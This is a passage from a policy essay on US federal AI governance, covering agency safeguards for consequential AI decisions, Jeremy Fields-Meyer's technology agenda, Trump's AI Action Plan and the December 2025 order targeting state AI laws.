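The fourth agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, DC, also expected to grant no waivers, but was still writing its procedure for handling them. Langevin worries more broadly that small agencies lack the staff to build these systems, even when their decisions have serious consequences. Her comparison supports that concern, but it covers only four agencies and mostly describes their plans. It does not show whether any of them tested a particular model properly or stopped using one that failed.

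Compliance was already poor before Trump's second term. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under earlier federal AI policies. Nearly half of agencies had failed to publish an inventory even though they demonstrably used machine learning.

Now that agencies need not notify individuals, the inventories may be the only place where the veteran can learn that VA uses such a model. For the 2024 inventories, OMB told agencies to include information about each system's risks and what they had done to reduce them. Friedler and Selbst wrote in 2025 that it was not yet clear whether Trump's OMB would keep asking for this information.

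### Safeguards and delay

Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, testified to the Senate in January 2024, before OMB had finished the first memo. She said that the Biden order struck a reasonable balance, but she feared that agencies would apply its precautions to harmless tools, such as software that reads handwriting on envelopes (Pahlka 2024, *Jennifer Pahlka on harnessing AI to improve government services and customer experience*).

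Pahlka also argued that the existing system was often not worth protecting. One in six eligibility decisions for SNAP, the federal food assistance program, was substantively wrong, and the error rate was 44% when procedural mistakes were included. Other applicants were stuck in backlogs, waiting for a decision. If AI could help these people, delaying it would also harm them, though that harm could not be blamed on an algorithm. She added that most agencies filing equity plans lacked the necessary data, partly because vendors controlled it.

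OMB answered part of this objection in M-24-10 by limiting the main safeguards to AI that is a principal basis for a significant decision. A tool that reads envelopes would not normally qualify. But agencies still had to review every AI use to decide which ones did, which took staff time.

Civil rights advocates had argued for testing a month before Pahlka's testimony. Upturn (2023), a nonprofit that works on technology and discrimination, told OMB that developers can almost always build several models that are equally accurate at the same task but may treat demographic groups differently. An agency that looks for a less discriminatory model can therefore usually find one without losing accuracy. Developers already compare models as they build them, so Upturn argued that comparing disparities as well was not a great burden. It noted that researchers had used such testing to find ways to reduce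 racial disparities in the models that select taxpayers for audits.

Upturn also pointed out that agencies without data on race can estimate it from surnames and locations, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau does when it checks lenders for discrimination. Upturn wanted OMB to allow a waiver of the testing requirement only when the law prevented an agency from collecting the data and no other method would work. OMB adopted a broader waiver.

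Upturn's argument is convincing on accuracy but less so on capacity. Someone at the agency has to estimate the missing data and compare the models, and Pahlka's main complaint was that the government had too few people with such skills and took nine months or more to hire them. But her SNAP figures show that the existing service was poor, not that AI safeguards had made it worse.

Trump's OMB followed some of Pahlka's advice. It told agencies to match precautions to the level of risk and to streamline approvals for closely related uses. But it removed protections from the most consequential decisions, whereas her examples of needless red tape were low-risk tools. Comparing a model's results across groups takes skilled staff, but adding a sentence about AI to a letter VA already has to send the veteran would take very little work.

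## His proposed technology agenda and the AI Action Plan

Fields-Meyer has said much less about what should replace the Biden order than about the dangers of repealing it. He outlined an agenda in *Tech Policy that (Actually) Serves the People*, a short commentary introducing his research at Harvard, and returned to the subject in an August 2026 essay advising Democrats. He doesn't mention Trump's AI Action Plan in either piece and appears not to have addressed it elsewhere.

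### The Harvard commentary

Fields-Meyer argued that American technology policy often starts from the "narratives and norms" of corporations, which can pay for the political operations that shape the debate. He saw a lasting gap in power between a few large companies and the people affected by their decisions. His examples were employers whose AI surveillance leads to injuries, landlords and supermarket chains that use algorithms to raise prices, crypto tools with hidden fees, and social media companies that sell young people's data.

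He wanted policy to serve three aims. "Agency" meant protecting people's civil and human rights and giving them more "power, voice, and choice". "Economic security" covered affordability, worker power and resilience. "Opportunity" meant that individuals, communities, small businesses and new founders could "compete meaningfully", and that powerful technologies would help solve ordinary people's problems.

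These are definitions for a research project, and he did not propose any laws. One of his four research questions was which "flagship policies" could return decisions about technology to ordinary people, and he did not answer it. The aims are too broad to settle hard cases. If a supermarket uses software to monitor its warehouse staff and passes the savings on to shoppers, groceries become more affordable but workers lose power, and he counts both affordability and worker power under economic security.

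Harvard published the commentary without a date. Julia Angwin, who wrote *On Courage* with Fields-Meyer, told Molloy in *We were already dissidents* that he was already at Harvard's Ash Center when she called him after the 2024 election. He ended the commentary by inviting people at Harvard to get in touch, as a new fellow might, so he probably wrote it in late 2024 or early 2025. It could predate the revocation and doesn't mention Trump or the Biden order, so it should not be read as a response to the revocation.

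If he wrote it in late 2024, the Biden order was still in force when he said the United States "has never established rigorous governance of technology". A few months earlier, he and Nelson had called the order the nation's best hedge against AI's risks. These views are consistent, since Biden had asked so little of companies.

### Advice to Democrats

In writing, Fields-Meyer has come closest to commenting on the revocation in The Contrarian's *Memo to Democrats*. He said that the second Trump administration had "mooted" his and his colleagues' efforts and quickly dismantled AI governance "in favor of deference to mutual enrichment with Silicon Valley". "Mooted" is too strong, because Trump's OMB kept much of Biden's system for government AI. Fields-Meyer also left out export controls that are hard to describe as deference, since they had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models less than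 two months earlier.

Fields-Meyer described his own part more modestly than his biographies do, writing that he had "worked with colleagues to develop" the order. He also criticized the Biden team's approach, recalling that even before the election he had felt they were "participating in a policy project while failing to cohere around a political one". In his view, most Americans did not know enough about AI, so officials were making policy without "a real mandate from the public". Fields-Meyer did not make the connection himself, but an order without public support is easier to revoke.

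By August 2026 he thought the mandate had arrived, mainly through local anger at data centers. He praised a "Data Center Bill of Rights" that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had introduced that week, saying it would give communities the power to reject new centers. *Rep. Khanna Introduces Data Center Bill of Rights* (2026), from Khanna's office, describes it as a resolution that calls for keeping data centers at least 2,500 feet from homes, schools and hospitals. Congress often uses resolutions to state a position without making law, so Fields-Meyer may have overstated its effect.

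He warned that Democrats would waste the opportunity if they stopped at data centers, just like he thought they had wasted public anger at Wall Street after the financial crisis. He wanted a broader platform built on "legibility and ambition". He wrote that phrases such as "fight algorithmic discrimination" need too much explanation, and that a president should be able to announce the main ideas in a State of the Union address. His models were universal healthcare, canceling student debt and banning non-compete agreements.

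As Fields-Meyer argued, these slogans did change public debate, but they are poor models for lasting policy. The Supreme Court struck down Biden's main student-debt plan in 2023, a federal judge blocked the ban on non-competes in 2024, and Congress has never enacted universal healthcare. Biden's officials had pursued the first two through agencies, without new legislation, as they did with AI. Fields-Meyer still had no flagship policy of his own, and he referred Democrats to groups such as the Roosevelt Institute and the AI Now Institute for the substance of technology reform.

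Fields-Meyer was right that the issue had become politically powerful. In *The Amazing Movement Against Data Centers, plus How to Be a Dissident* (2026), a podcast episode from The Nation that also featured Fields-Meyer, the writer David Wallace-Wells said that 75% of Americans did not want a data center in their community and 55% supported a national moratorium. He said that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had also paused data center development. Because the opposition crosses party lines, Democrats will have a harder time claiming the issue. And people who object to a nearby data center might not support privacy laws or limits on workplace surveillance, although Wallace-Wells heard wider fears about AI among the protesters.

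Some advisers thought Democrats should avoid this fight. In *Can Democrats Afford to Take On Big Tech or Leave It Alone*, from Rep. Lieu's office, a consultant named Glover argued that the party should use its limited capacity for investigations on easier targets, such as crypto scammers. Technology executives are powerful, she said, and "we need them on our side". Her argument concerned investigations more than legislation, but it shows that the party had not settled on the confrontation Fields-Meyer wanted. Democrats won both houses of Congress that November and will have to decide whether to pursue it.

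### What the AI Action Plan contains

The January 2025 order called for the AI Action Plan (Brookings, *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, 2025), which the White House published on 23 July 2025. The 28-page plan covers government purchasing, research, infrastructure and energy, with the goal of "global dominance in artificial intelligence" (Hendrix, *Considering Trump's AI Plan and the Future It Portends*, 2025). Like the Biden order, it mostly assigns tasks to agencies.

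The AI Action Plan directed the White House science office to ask businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to work with agencies to revise or repeal them. It also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to review investigations begun under Biden and past settlements that might burden AI innovation.

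In December 2025, the FTC acted on this by setting aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a small company whose writing tool could produce detailed fake customer reviews. The agency concluded that the original complaint had not established a violation of the law. Republican commissioners had opposed the case from the start, so they might have reopened it even without the plan.

The AI Action Plan used "bias" to mean political slant in what AI models write. It recommended that agencies buy language models only from developers whose systems were free of such slant, and Trump signed an order to that effect the day the plan came out. The plan also recommended that the government's standards institute remove references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. Biden's civil rights provisions had addressed a different problem, discrimination by algorithms.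 A company could satisfy the new purchasing rule with a politically neutral chatbot and still sell landlords software that rejects disabled tenants more often.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the plan would "fuel growth, opportunity, and innovation for everyone, everywhere". Sarah Myers West, who co-directs one of the groups Fields-Meyer recommends, thought it read like a "wish list" for the big AI companies. AI Now Institute's *Trump's Big Beautiful L.L.M* quotes both. Fields-Meyer may well agree with her but has not said so.

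Some critics of the plan praised its proposals on evaluation and security, which included testing advanced models for national security risks and funding research into how models work internally and how to control them. In its statement *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge called these proposals and the promotion of open models "all critically important policy pursuits". But the group found the plan as a whole "starkly divided between political posturing and serious science" and thought it did far too little about access to training data, computing power and research talent.

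This part of the plan is also relevant to the 2024 warning about engineered pathogens. Trump's officials took that risk seriously enough to recommend model testing and stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders.

### State laws and the December 2025 order

Three weeks before the plan came out, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In the plan, the administration used a milder form of pressure, directing agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding. It added that Washington should not interfere with prudent state laws.

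Trump went further on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The FTC and the FCC were to consider whether federal rules could override state ones. An opinion article in Common Dreams called the order a threat to the states and evidence of the technology industry's influence over Trump.

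A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Preemption, the use of federal power to override state law, requires an act of Congress or an agency rule that Congress has authorized. The task force can ask a court to strike down a state law, but it needs a legal argument beyond the order itself. Much of the order's force therefore comes from the threat of lawsuits and lost grants, which may discourage legislatures from passing laws.

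Trump also asked his advisers to draft legislation, and the White House released its framework in March 2026. *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* (Smith, 2026) lists the framework's seven priorities, including protecting children, safeguarding communities near new AI infrastructure and preempting state laws. Congress appears not to have passed such a law by early December 2026. The December 2025 order still guides federal agencies, but states can enforce their AI laws unless a court stops them. Preemption will probably be harder to pass once Democrats control Congress in January, unless it comes with federal protections they want.

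Days before Trump's June order on advanced models, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) complained that the administration was backing away from its light-touch approach. It said some officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug".

### The plan and his three aims

Fields-Meyer has not compared the plan with his own aims, so the comparison here is not his.

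Fields-Meyer's agenda and the AI Action Plan are closest on opportunity. Trump's officials wanted to give startups and academic researchers better access to computing power, and to encourage open models that anyone can download and adapt. Both measures could help new founders compete, although Public Knowledge considered the computing support inadequate. Deregulation can also benefit small firms, as it did Rytr.

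The argument for preemption rests on the same aim. Trump said in the December order that fifty sets of state rules are especially hard on startups, and a large company can afford more compliance lawyers than a new one. The argument's weakness is that the administration began challenging state laws before Congress had agreed on anything to replace them. Fields-Meyer, who had supported AI bills in California in July 2024, made a related complaint about data centers in The Contrarian, writing that without meaningful federal standards, communities have to negotiate on their own with some of the world's most powerful companies.

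The plan only partly serves economic security. It recommends AI training, retraining for workers who lose their jobs and better data on AI's effects on employment. These might make workers more resilient, but the plan does nothing about workplace surveillance or union power. The administration did act on one of his pricing examples outside the plan. RealPage makes software that recommends rents to landlords, and in November 2025 it reached a settlement with the Justice Department that limits its use of landlords' confidential data.

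His agenda and the AI Action Plan conflict most over agency. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, required companies to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them on matters such as a job, a loan or a home. People could then correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where feasible. Colorado later postponed the law, and Trump singled it out in the December order, saying that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false results. That objection makes some sense for a chatbot answering factual questions, but much less for tenant screening, where the software's prediction may be wrong.

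### Writing on dissent

Nelson has continued to speak about Trump's AI policy, including in January 2026 at *One Year Later*, a panel held by the technology research institute Data & Society. Fields-Meyer spent most of this period working on the subject of dissent. After the 2024 election, he and Angwin, an investigative reporter who had long covered corporate surveillance, began interviewing dissidents from repressive countries. They published "So You Want to Be a Dissident?" in The New Yorker on 12 April 2025 and expanded it into *On Courage*, for which they interviewed more than 100 people.

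Angwin and Fields-Meyer opened the essay by describing Trump's orders against law firms, the detention of foreign students and the purging of civil servants, but did not mention the revocation of the Biden order there. Technology comes up mainly as a danger to people who oppose the government. In *A Threat Model for Opposing Authoritarianism*, Angwin (2025) summarized the essay's advice, which includes using encrypted messaging, deleting old posts and keeping separate phones for work and personal life. She also said that she herself had not foreseen that the government would work with a technology executive to "strip-mine all of our data" from its own databases and use it against political enemies.

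She told Molloy that by the end of the research she had concluded "the real protection is your community". She thinks people should still encrypt their messages, but that neighbors and friends who will speak up for them matter more.

Fields-Meyer has said little about AI in interviews about the book. He told The Nation about a Rutgers chemistry professor who asked ChatGPT how universities could form a mutual-defense pact modeled on NATO, and called it "one of those AI for good uses". Faculty from more than 175 campuses eventually joined. On the Ash Center's podcast *Terms of Engagement* in 2026, he described a civil rights lawyer at HUD who concluded that the administration would effectively stop enforcing the Fair Housing Act. The lawyer spoke out, lost his job and took his concerns to Congress. Fields-Meyer did not connect the case to screening software.

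Angwin has become pessimistic about legislation. She told Molloy that she had once hoped for a comprehensive privacy law, and that people "can't really count on the government to do this for us". Fields-Meyer seems more hopeful. Less than six weeks after *On Courage* came out, he was urging Democrats to campaign on an ambitious program of technology reform.
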